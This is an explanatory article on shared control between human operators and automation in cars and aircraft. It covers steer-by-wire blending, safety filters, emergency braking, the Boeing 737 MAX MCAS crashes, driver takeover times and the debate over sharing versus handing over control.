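### Mixing signals in a steer-by-wire car

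In a steer-by-wire car, no shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. Sensors measure the driver's steering, and a computer sets the angle of the road wheels, so it can mix the driver's input with the automation's. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) calls this "indirect" shared control and calls haptic shared control "direct".

With steer-by-wire, the computer can apply the blending formula to the driver's steering angle and its own. If the driver turns the wheel to 0.2 radians, with the computer's angle at 0 and α at 0.25, the car steers as if the wheel were at 0.15 radians, the same result as with the tense driver and the motor. But the actual wheel stays at 0.2 radians, and the driver feels no resistance unless the designer adds some.

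Tensing the arms does not change the weight either. To make the car steer at 0.2 radians, the driver must turn the wheel to about 0.27. If the software then raises α to 0.5, the car's steering angle drops to about 0.13 even though the driver's hands have not moved.

A driver can feel what the computer is doing through a motor on the steering wheel, but the meaning of the force depends on the design. Abbink and colleagues describe an aircraft control stick that the automation pushes to show its own actions. If the pilot holds the stick in the centre against these pushes, the aircraft follows the automation's command. Moving the stick away from the centre adds the pilot's own input. The pilot therefore has to resist the force to accept the automation's steering, whereas a driver with a haptic steering wheel accepts it by giving way. Abbink and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for pilots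 to know when and how to disagree.

Haptic shared control is still possible with steer-by-wire. The driver and a motor can move the steering wheel together, and the road wheels can follow the steering wheel's position as they would with a mechanical connection.

### From simulators to production cars

Sarabia and colleagues count some commercial lane-centring systems as shared control with fixed authority, because they help the driver follow the lane without taking over completely. The system stays on when the driver steers a little to one side, and the driver feels its torque. Other lane-keeping systems act only when the car reaches the edge of the lane.

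Designs differ in how they respond when the driver pushes harder. In a system that trades control, the driver has to interrupt the automation to steer and then switch it on again. Griffiths and Gillespie objected to this because the driver loses the automation's precision just when conditions become difficult. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* describes a steering strategy that lets the driver take over without fully deactivating the automation.

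Personalized paths and authority that adapts to the driver have much less support from tests on real roads. Of the 20 experiments that Sarabia and colleagues reviewed, only one, published in 2022, used a real vehicle. The rest used simulators, and more than half of those simulators did not move, so their drivers could not feel the car swerve. Half the experiments had 12 drivers or fewer. Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020) had already tested simpler guidance outside the simulator, comparing three kinds of lane-keeping assistance in truck driving. Some applied torque continuously, and others only when the truck strayed too far from its path.

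According to Sarabia and colleagues, Toyota and other manufacturers are working on closer cooperation between driver and automation as well as on full automation. Hands-free systems, such as the one from Stellantis and Wayve, remove the physical connection that haptic shared control depends on. A driver whose hands are off the wheel cannot feel which way the motor is turning it, and has to watch the road to notice a steering mistake.

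## When should the machine be able to overrule the person?

The steering motor in Griffiths and Gillespie's simulator was too weak to stop a driver who wanted to leave the centreline. In a powered wheelchair or a steer-by-wire car, a computer between the controls and the wheels can change any command, however firmly the person insists, so its designer has to decide when it should.

### The smallest safe correction

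The rule for a safety filter fits in one line:

final command = arg min (u − h)², over all safe commands u

Here h is the person's command, and "arg min" means the u with the smallest squared difference from h. If h is safe, the difference is zero and the person gets exactly what they asked for.

A wheelchair that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs v²/(2 × 1) metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. With half a metre of free floor ahead, its highest safe speed is √(2 × 1 × 0.5), or 1 metre per second. The filter allows a request for 0.8 metres per second, because the chair could stop within 32 centimetres. At 1.5 metres per second the chair would need more than a metre, so the filter cuts the speed to 1. The limit falls as the chair approaches an obstacle, reaching 0.5 metres per second when 12.5 centimetres remain. LUCI's speed limits follow the same principle.

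Linear blending would also slow the careful user. If the computer preferred 0.4 metres per second and α were 0.5, someone who asked for a safe 0.8 would get 0.6.

A filter also handles the pillar better. If the pillar blocks all headings within 10 degrees of straight ahead, a user who steers 20 degrees left keeps that heading, while one who steers 5 degrees left is shifted to 10 degrees left. A user who steers straight at the pillar is equally far from both edges, so the filter needs another rule for choosing a side or stopping.

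The speed limit is only as accurate as the braking and sensor figures used to calculate it. On a wet floor where the chair can brake only half as hard, the true limit is 0.71 metres per second, and the filter wrongly allows the request for 0.8. Designers can guard against this by assuming weak brakes and slow sensors, but the chair will then often slow down when nothing is wrong.

### Acting early or at the last moment

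With this speed limit, the user can continue at 0.8 metres per second until the obstacle is 32 centimetres away, and then the chair has to brake as hard as it can. Many recent filters start sooner by using a control barrier function. This is a measure of safety, s, that is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands for which

rate of change of s ≥ −k × s

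so s can shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly near zero. For the wheelchair, s could be the free distance minus the stopping distance. If k is 2 per second, a chair moving at 0.8 metres per second starts to slow gently 72 centimetres from the obstacle. If k is 10, it waits until 40 centimetres.

Balachandran, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Creating Predictive Haptic Feedback For Obstacle Avoidance*, describe the trade-off for cars: early intervention is smoother but interferes more with the driver. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested how people react to each kind, with 83 drivers in a racing simulator. (This is a different Oh from the author of *Natural Gradient Shared Control*.)

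The researchers trained their program for three weeks on a simulated Silverstone circuit. It learned to estimate the smallest gap the car would have from then on, to the edge of the track or the nearest car, if someone drove it as safely as possible. One group of 29 people drove with a last-resort filter, which did nothing until the estimated gap reached zero and then took over completely. Another 29 had a smooth filter, which let the estimated gap shrink by at most 30 per cent in each thirtieth of a second. The remaining 25 had no filter, although the researchers told everyone that they might get help.

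With the smooth filter, drivers almost never crashed or left the track, a significant improvement over driving without a filter. Most of the gain came from staying on the track, since collisions did not differ significantly between the groups. The smooth filter was not significantly safer than the last-resort one, but people liked it better. It intervened for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-resort filter, but its average change to the driver's input was about 40 per cent smaller. Drivers felt significantly more in control with it than with the last-resort filter, and not significantly less in control than drivers who had no filter. People may therefore care more about how abruptly a machine overrules them than about how often it does so.

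For each correction, the smooth filter tried 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the command of a cautious fallback program, and used the one closest to the driver's command that passed the safety check. This is linear blending with the smallest safe α, and a mixture that steered towards the pillar would fail the check. But the search can miss a better command that is not a mixture. If the driver steers 5 degrees left and the fallback program 20 degrees right, the first safe mixture might be 10 degrees right, even if 10 degrees left is also safe and closer to what the driver wanted. Oh and colleagues also tried searching all possible commands, but that was less safe because the learned estimate of room was not accurate enough. Because the filter relies on that estimate, the near-absence of crashes in tests does not prove that it is safe.

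Each driver also drove for five minutes without help before and after the main ten-minute session. In the last five minutes, both groups that had used a filter drove slower laps than they had with it, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, but they are what one would expect if the help had replaced practice.

### Keeping a car within its envelope

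A car can spin or collide, so a steering filter has to limit more than speed and distance. Erlien, Fujita and Gerdes, at Stanford, designed one for steer-by-wire cars around two "safe envelopes". The stability envelope limits how fast the car rotates and how far it slides sideways. The obstacle envelope is the free space on the road. *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Brown, Funke and colleagues, 2016) uses the same two envelopes in a car that drives itself.

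In the shared version, the computer repeatedly searches for a path over the next few seconds that stays inside both envelopes. It favours the path where the sideways force at the front tyres most closely matches what the driver is asking for, with more weight on the earlier part of the path. If the driver's steering can begin a safe path, the computer doesn't change it.

The two envelopes can conflict. In *Incorporating Non-Linear Tire Dynamics*, Erlien, Funke and Gerdes (2014) found in simulations of aggressive manoeuvres that avoiding a collision sometimes competes with keeping the car stable. A sharp swerve may be the only way to avoid a stopped lorry but may also start a spin, so the designer has to decide in advance which limit the system should break first.

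At MIT, Anderson, Iagnemma and colleagues gave the computer more control as the danger increased. Their program planned the safest available path and calculated how close that path would bring the tyres to losing grip. The driver had full control when there was plenty of grip to spare, and the computer's share of the steering rose as the margin shrank. In 2012 MIT reported more than 1,200 trials with a small utility vehicle on an obstacle course. There were few collisions, and most happened because the camera had failed to detect an obstacle.

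Toyota has compared its version of the idea, Guardian, with a fighter jet, in which the pilot flies with the stick while a computer keeps the aircraft within its limits. Toyota Research Institute's *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024) describes a controller that matches the driver's inputs unless they would lead to a spin or take the car off the track.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) tested a barrier function from the same institute in a real car with a human driver. The function uses the angle between where the car is pointing and where it is going, and how fast the car is turning. On a graph of these two quantities, the safe region is an ellipse. A car that goes far enough outside the ellipse will spin whatever the driver does.

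The driver drifted in circles and figures of eight on a closed course, in a car that handled like an ordinary one on a slippery surface. When the car neared the edge of the ellipse, the filter cut the driving torque by up to 407 newton-metres. It also turned the road wheels up to about 21 degrees further against the slide than the driver had. In one stretch, the car never slid at more than 41 degrees, but a simulation that used the driver's unfiltered commands ended in a spin. This comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because a driver who felt the car begin to spin would have changed those commands. Each calculation took less than 50 microseconds on average, so the method might run on the less powerful computers in production cars.

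### Evidence from the road

Ordinary cars have overruled their drivers for decades. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to make them match. It works in a smaller range of conditions than the drifting filter.

When the US road safety regulator made stability control compulsory in 2007, it estimated that the system would prevent 34 per cent of single-vehicle crashes in passenger cars and 59 per cent in sport utility vehicles. It expected this to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had the system. These estimates drew on the crash records of models that already had stability control, whose buyers may have been more careful than average. That could explain part of the lower crash rate in those models, but probably not a reduction as large as a third.

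Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, estimated in 2025 that the technology cut front-to-rear crashes by about half. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) sets a stricter standard for all new light vehicles and extends it to pedestrian detection. *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate* (AASHTO Journal) reports that the regulator expected this standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

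Most new cars have some form of automatic braking. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, reports that all 20 carmakers in a voluntary scheme have met its targets. But a car could qualify by slowing by 10 miles an hour in a single test at 12 or 25 miles an hour. The federal standard requires cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark.

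In 2024, NHTSA called automatic emergency braking mature enough to require in every new car. In November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, saying in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a road safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

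Automatic braking is harder at high speed partly because the car needs more distance to stop. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and 48 metres from 62. At the higher speed, the system has to recognize an obstacle with enough certainty to brake hard from six times as far away.

### Braking for nothing

If a car brakes hard on an open motorway, the driver behind may run into it. In October 2021, Tesla sent cars testing its most advanced driver assistance a software update that could trigger false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars. In its recall notice, it attributed the problem to a communication fault between two computer chips, which led to wrong estimates of other vehicles' speeds. The company knew of no crashes or injuries, and it corrected the fault with another update.

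How sure the machine should be before it intervenes depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the person is about to crash, b the harm that the intervention would prevent if so, and c the harm it would cause if not. Intervening does more good than harm on average if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or

p > c/(b + c)

If an unnecessary stop does a tenth as much harm as the crash it might have prevented, the machine should brake whenever the probability of a crash is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Most of its stops could then be unnecessary, and braking would still do less harm overall than not braking. If an unnecessary stop does as much harm as a crash, the probability has to be above 50 per cent.

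The formula treats each intervention separately, but the harm from false alarms accumulates. Drivers who have experienced several may switch the system off and lose its protection in a real emergency. NHTSA asked in its proposal for data on false braking and the danger of unexpected stops, so the regulator does not regard c as settled.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A control program called MCAS repeatedly overruled the pilots in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aeroplane handled when its nose was high. If a sensor showed the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

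The aeroplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Indonesian investigators found that the one used on the Lion Air flight read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a thumb switch to move the tail back, and five seconds later MCAS could push again. The captain and MCAS countered each other more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

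During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each push from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of tail movement, but nothing limited the total. Two full pushes that the pilots did not counter could move the tail almost to the end of its travel.

The pilots had no clear explanation of what was wrong. Their manual did not describe MCAS, and the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on that aeroplane. The faulty reading also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. Pulling back on the column normally stopped automatic nose-down trim, but it did not stop MCAS. Two switches could cut power to the tail's electric motor, and a crew that had the same problem in the same aeroplane the day before had used them and landed safely.

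The Ethiopian pilots had information about MCAS that Boeing sent out after the first crash, and they used the switches to turn off the tail's motor. By then the aeroplane was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's hand wheel. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

US regulators approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. It now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never so far that the pilots cannot hold it up with the column. The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every MAX, and pilots must practise for such failures in a simulator.

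When its two sensors disagree, the redesigned MCAS cannot determine which one is wrong, so it switches itself off. That is acceptable because pilots can fly the aeroplane without MCAS, just as a driver can manage without automatic emergency braking. A steer-by-wire car cannot switch off its steering, so it needs enough sensors and computers to keep working when one fails.

An override works best if it is something a person would do anyway in an emergency, such as pulling back on the control column or turning the wheel. Pilots had to diagnose the problem before using the cut-off switches, while alarms were sounding and the plane's nose was dropping. But a natural action can also cancel the automation's help by accident, as when a Tesla driver in Florida pressed the accelerator and overrode the car's speed control before a fatal crash in 2019.

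People also need to know that the machine has acted. In Oh and colleagues' racing simulator, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of every correction. *The Virtual Wheel Concept for Supportive Steering Feedback During Active Steering Interventions* (2014), by Stanford engineers, describes using torque on the steering wheel to support the computer's corrections in steer-by-wire cars. Neither signal gives the reason for a correction, which the Lion Air pilots needed most. NHTSA's proposal would add a test of whether emergency braking systems detect their own malfunctions and alert the driver.

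Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, trace the MCAS failures to a fixed share of authority combined with faulty sensor data. Letting the share adapt may not help. If a program sets its own authority by how hard the pilot seems to be working, faulty assistance can change the pilot's workload and so shift the limits that should contain the fault.

One safeguard against faulty automation is to filter its command instead of the pilot's. A computer simulates how the flight would have gone without assistance, and the filter weakens the assistance whenever the real flight strays too far from that simulation. It can always satisfy this limit by reducing the assistance to zero. In simulations of an F-16 following a changing pitch angle, four kinds of faulty assistance increased the tracking error by between 8 and 77 per cent compared with the pilot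 alone. With the filter, the error ranged from 13 per cent lower than the pilot alone to 11 per cent higher.

The filter also weakened assistance that was working properly. Good assistance reduced the error by 30 per cent without the filter, but by only 13 per cent with it. The simulations used a set of equations in place of a human pilot and gave the filter the exact pitch angle the pilot was aiming for. In a real cockpit, the computer would have to infer this angle from the pilot's movements and the flight plan, and a wrong inference could make it block good assistance or let faulty assistance through.

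## Is it safer to share the driving continuously or to hand it over?

A safety filter acts only when something is about to go wrong. The rest of the time, designers of cars with imperfect automation can have the driver and the car either trade control of the steering or share it continuously through the wheel.

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink argued about this question in front of their students for ten years before putting the debate in writing in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022). Abbink defends sharing control, de Winter defends trading it, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. They agree about the problems people have when supervising automation, but disagree about whether sharing control solves them.

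### Six pitfalls

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator watches a machine that nearly always works, and has to take over in situations its designers did not foresee. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and the operator has had little recent practice at any of it.

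De Winter and colleagues list six pitfalls of automation, the first of which is a loss of awareness. A supervising driver may fail to notice a hazard, understand it or anticipate what will happen next. They may also lose track of which mode the automation is in, for example by thinking that lane centring is on when it has switched off. But in some experiments, drivers with a reason to watch the road noticed more with automation than without it, probably because they had less to do.

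Deskilling is the loss of skill through lack of practice. In a 1958 experiment, people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and tried again one or two years later. They were worse at first but regained their skill in about 15 minutes, which is far longer than a driver has in an emergency. Direct evidence of deskilling from automation is scarce. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew worse by hand in a simulator than short-haul pilots, but the two groups flew different types of aircraft.

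Automation can also make the workload uneven. The driver has almost nothing to do for hours, then has to work out what has gone wrong and deal with it immediately.

The other three pitfalls concern how people use the automation. Behavioural adaptation is a change in behaviour that cancels some of a device's safety benefit. Ships sailed faster once they had radar, and drivers in a simulator chose higher speeds with adaptive cruise control. Misuse means relying on automation more than its reliability justifies, and disuse means leaving it off when it would help, often because of false alarms. Better automation can make misuse more likely, because a driver who has never experienced a failure has little reason to expect one.

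### What happens in a handover?

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 kilometres an hour while the driver reads messages on a phone. The car's sensors detect a stationary vehicle ahead, and an alarm sounds for the driver to take over. The driver looks up, puts the phone down, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. They also have to find the hazard, check whether the next lane is free and decide whether to brake or steer. After acting, they need more time to bring the car under steady control.

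Some of these steps overlap, and drivers may have their hands ready before they understand the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite evidence that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly changes across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually define this as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel.

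The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, which here is the stationary vehicle. Many experiments use 7 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, the car is 233 metres from the stationary vehicle when the request is made. A driver who responds in 2.7 seconds has 143 metres left, and one who takes 5 seconds has 67 metres. The car needs 69 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so the slower driver has to steer round the vehicle, with very little time to check the next lane.

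### How long do drivers take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, with averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so nobody had to hurry. The table shows how much various conditions changed the average in experiments that compared them directly.

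| Condition | Change in takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better established. It likely occurs because putting the device down and moving the arms to the wheel takes longer than noticing the alarm. A phone mounted on the dashboard would avoid much of that delay.

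The effect of practice supports Bainbridge's argument. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, often within the same session, but a driver on the road might go months between urgent takeovers. Most of the studies tested each person more than once, and some left out people who never responded, so their averages probably make drivers look faster than they would be on the road.

The average takeover time also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and they are the most likely to crash. Takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot show which time budget is safe, because a crash may come from a very rare response, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) cites evidence that long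 periods of automated driving make people sleepier, especially on monotonous roads.

Nearly all these studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. The difference may have less to do with simulators than with the drivers, who were probably testing the cars and watching the road.

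### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time because they used it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. A short takeover time may therefore mean that the driver had no time to look. Across the 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, shorter times went with harsher braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Reacting quickly does not necessarily cause crashes, since drivers react fastest when they are already in danger, but a designer should not judge a warning only by how quickly people respond to it.

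Giving drivers more time to take over helps up to a point. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long the driver will need, then adding a buffer. In ten studies that recommended a time budget, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended budget left another 6 seconds. To give drivers that long at 120 kilometres an hour, the car would have to detect the problem 288 metres away. The 6 seconds is a rough guide at best, because most of the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried. If the request comes much too early, the driver may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm.

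### Takeovers without a request

Drivers of partially automated cars often take over without a request from the car. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 such takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analysed 6,206 in detail, excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction.

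In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, so both were briefly controlling the car even though the system was designed for traded control. The researchers also compared the automation's driving with a model of how people brake. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than it would have under the model, which suggests that many were watching and stepped in when the automation braked too late or too gently.

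The danger often increased after the driver took over. In 2,031 events, the gap to the vehicle ahead was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

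The takeover itself did not necessarily make the situation worse, because the time to collision can fall even when the driver is doing the right thing. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 6 seconds. If the driver brakes gently and the closing speed falls to 4.5 metres per second over the next second, the gap shrinks to about 25 metres and the time to collision falls to 5.6 seconds. But a car whose automatic braking stays ready during that second is safer than one that leaves everything to the driver, and Wang and Zhou recommend that cars keep assessing the danger after a takeover.

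### Do reminders keep drivers watching?

Car makers monitor drivers to try to keep them alert while they supervise the automation. The simplest systems measure small forces on the steering wheel to detect the driver's hands, and others use a camera to track the head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a reminder, then stronger warnings, and may finally slow down and lock the driver out of the automation.

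IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and soon learned to work around its limits. At that time the car monitored attention only through the steering wheel. A wheel sensor is easy to get around because it measures what the hands are doing, not where the driver is looking. The study had too few drivers to show whether attention reminders prevent crashes.

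Cameras should improve driver monitoring, but car makers have not used them consistently. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reported that none of the 14 systems IIHS rated in 2024 did well in every safeguard category. At least one system did well in each category, so the technology for better monitoring already existed.

Attention can also decline as drivers get used to a system. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers of a Range Rover Evoque were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with adaptive cruise control on, increasingly so with experience, though they did not text more often. Drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also steers, were more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually. De Winter counts Pilot Assist as haptic shared control, so a system meant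 to keep the driver's hands on the wheel may not do so.

### The case for sharing

Abbink argues that the six pitfalls come from traded control, not from automation itself. The same sensors and software can either steer the car alone or push on a wheel that the driver is holding. Traded control works in airliners because airlines select and train their pilots, each cockpit has two of them, and they usually have more time to respond when something fails. Most drivers are amateurs and may have only seconds to respond.

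With haptic shared control, a driver can feel what the automation is doing and correct it without switching it off. Abbink expects this to keep drivers aware of the road and the automation's limits, spread their workload more evenly and preserve their skills. Drivers would still adapt their behaviour to the automation, but he thinks designers can deal with this. He would also accept traded control once car makers trust their automation enough to take responsibility for it.

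His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Everyone who had let the automation drive left the road, while those who had been sharing control stayed in their lane. In the Delft experiment in which guidance shut down before a bend, however, drivers who had used the strongest guidance strayed further than those who had never had any. When the motor does more of the work, sharing becomes more like handing over, and the driver loses more help when the motor stops.

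### The case against

De Winter replies that shared control brings little benefit in ordinary driving. On a narrow road in a simulator, guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the middle of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. On a wider road, the distance fell from 23 centimetres to between 14 and 16. If the aim is to stay in the middle, automation alone can do it better.

Drivers may also use the help to go faster. Melman and colleagues found in a 2017 simulator study that people averaged 113.3 kilometres an hour with steering guidance and 105.7 without it. A car travelling 7 per cent faster needs about 15 per cent more braking distance, which could easily outweigh a centimetre or two of better lane keeping. Drivers did not speed up when the guidance weakened above a set speed, so designers can prevent this, though De Winter would rather use a speed limiter.

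People can rely too much on the guidance as well. Griffiths and Gillespie's drivers hit more obstacles with it, although they knew the motor could not detect obstacles. De Winter says that physically guiding people's movements does not generally help them learn and may hinder them, so shared control could also lead to deskilling. Nobody knows whether it would deskill drivers more or less than traded control, because finding out would take a long study of drivers who used each.

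When driving is shared continuously, the driver and the software can apply opposing forces to the steering wheel, for example if the software plans to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane. Drivers in one survey gave lower trust ratings to lane-keeping systems that apply torque to the wheel than to adaptive cruise control, partly because of discomfort. The driver can also lose track of whether the system is on, because the motor applies almost no force when the driver is already following its path.

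De Winter's strongest argument concerns emergencies. In a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, a pedestrian appeared and the automation steered to avoid a collision. In one condition it steered alone, with the driver's wheel disconnected. In two others it pushed on the wheel, strongly in one and weakly in the other. The researchers also programmed it to steer into oncoming traffic on some trials, to test whether drivers could stop it.

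From these results, de Winter estimates how many crashes would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and into traffic in the other 1 per cent. Automation alone would crash 10 times, each time because it steered the wrong way, compared with 55 crashes under strong guidance and 228 under weak guidance. With shared control, drivers can sometimes correct the automation's mistakes, but they far more often spoil a correct manoeuvre or fail to add enough steering of their own.

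This is a good argument for letting a machine act alone in some emergencies, but not evidence for handovers, because no driver in the experiment had to take over. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. On the many journeys without an emergency, software could cause a crash by swerving for a pedestrian who isn't there.

Abbink excludes automatic emergency braking and steering from the debate because they act only briefly, when a person could not react in time. De Winter calls this a fallacy because it removes the best counterexample by definition. The disagreement matters less to a designer, who can use both approaches in one car, with haptic lane keeping for the whole journey and automatic braking in the last second before a crash. Combining shared steering with automatic emergency steering, however, would take more research.

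### Where they agree

Petermeijer finds gaps in both arguments. Abbink assumes that a driver with hands on the wheel is paying attention, but there is little evidence for this. De Winter blames nearly all crashes on human error, but we can infer little about automation from that, because the law already holds drivers responsible as long as the car works as designed.

Very few researchers have compared sharing and trading directly. Petermeijer and colleagues tested both on a track in 2022, using the same steering software, which guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over and switched the automation off, while with shared control they corrected its path but had to push against the motor. Drivers preferred sharing, though the test involved one kind of mistake and both ways of correcting it could be annoying.

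Both sides agree that the answer depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, the car can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take over, so traded control makes sense, especially if the car can stop safely when the driver doesn't respond. Mercedes-Benz's first Level 3 system, which worked this way, drove at up to 60 kilometres an hour on certain motorway sections and gave the driver 10 seconds' notice. In a town, nobody can predict how much time the driver will have, so the driver should share control or at least keep their hands near the wheel. In the most complex traffic, the driver should do all the steering.

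This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the three researchers based its performance curves on judgement, not measurements. They also expected traded control to suit more roads as automation improved. Car makers are now testing that expectation with supervised hands-free driving from door to door, which extends traded control to towns, where Petermeijer would still want drivers' hands near the wheel.

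Driverless cars avoid the choice because they have no driver to hand over to. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Insurance claims and crash records might show whether supervised automation makes driving much safer or much more dangerous. IIHS (2024) reported studies of Nissan and BMW cars by its own researchers and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute. IIHS president Harkey concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

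The Nissan results looked much better at first. In police records from 17 US states, Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54 per cent for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62 per cent for those with ProPILOT Assist, which also centres the car in its lane.

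But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was as large on slow roads as on motorways. Drivers use such systems mainly on motorways, and below 37 miles an hour the lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The system should therefore prevent few crashes on slow roads, and something else about these cars or their owners probably explained the difference. Headlights may have been part of it, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the differences in crash rates were largest in the dark.

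Among the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes. Insurance claims also showed no significant extra benefit from it for either make. None of the records indicated whether the system was on when the car crashed, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The cars were five to eleven years old, and newer systems may do better.

The evidence is stronger for features that act only when there is danger. *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (Axios, 2026) reports a Highway Loss Data Institute study in which automatic emergency braking alone was associated with 13 per cent fewer property damage claims, and a full package of features with up to 39 per cent fewer. According to *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (IIHS), the study covered Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, and the package included adaptive cruise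 control, lane departure prevention and automatic braking in reverse, but not lane centring. The study therefore supports brief interventions but doesn't show whether continuous steering help adds anything.

### Systems that stay on when the driver steers

Lane-centring systems in production cars respond differently when the driver turns the wheel a little. At the time of the survey in *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on and let the driver move within the lane, while Tesla's and General Motors' stopped centring the car. Tesla drivers then had to switch the system back on, but GM's could resume by itself once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane.

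IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a study in which 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation watched videos of a car like their own passing a pickup truck with a trailer. Owners whose systems stay on when the driver steers were 40 per cent less likely than other owners to choose hands-free driving when the truck was close to their lane, and 48 per cent less likely when it had been weaving. They were also more willing to steer to one side, even on an empty road.

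IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) favours systems that share the steering, because drivers may be reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time. Hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the survey groups, because each group included one make that allowed it and one that did not. But Ford and Tesla owners may differ in other ways, and people do not always act as they say they would in a survey.

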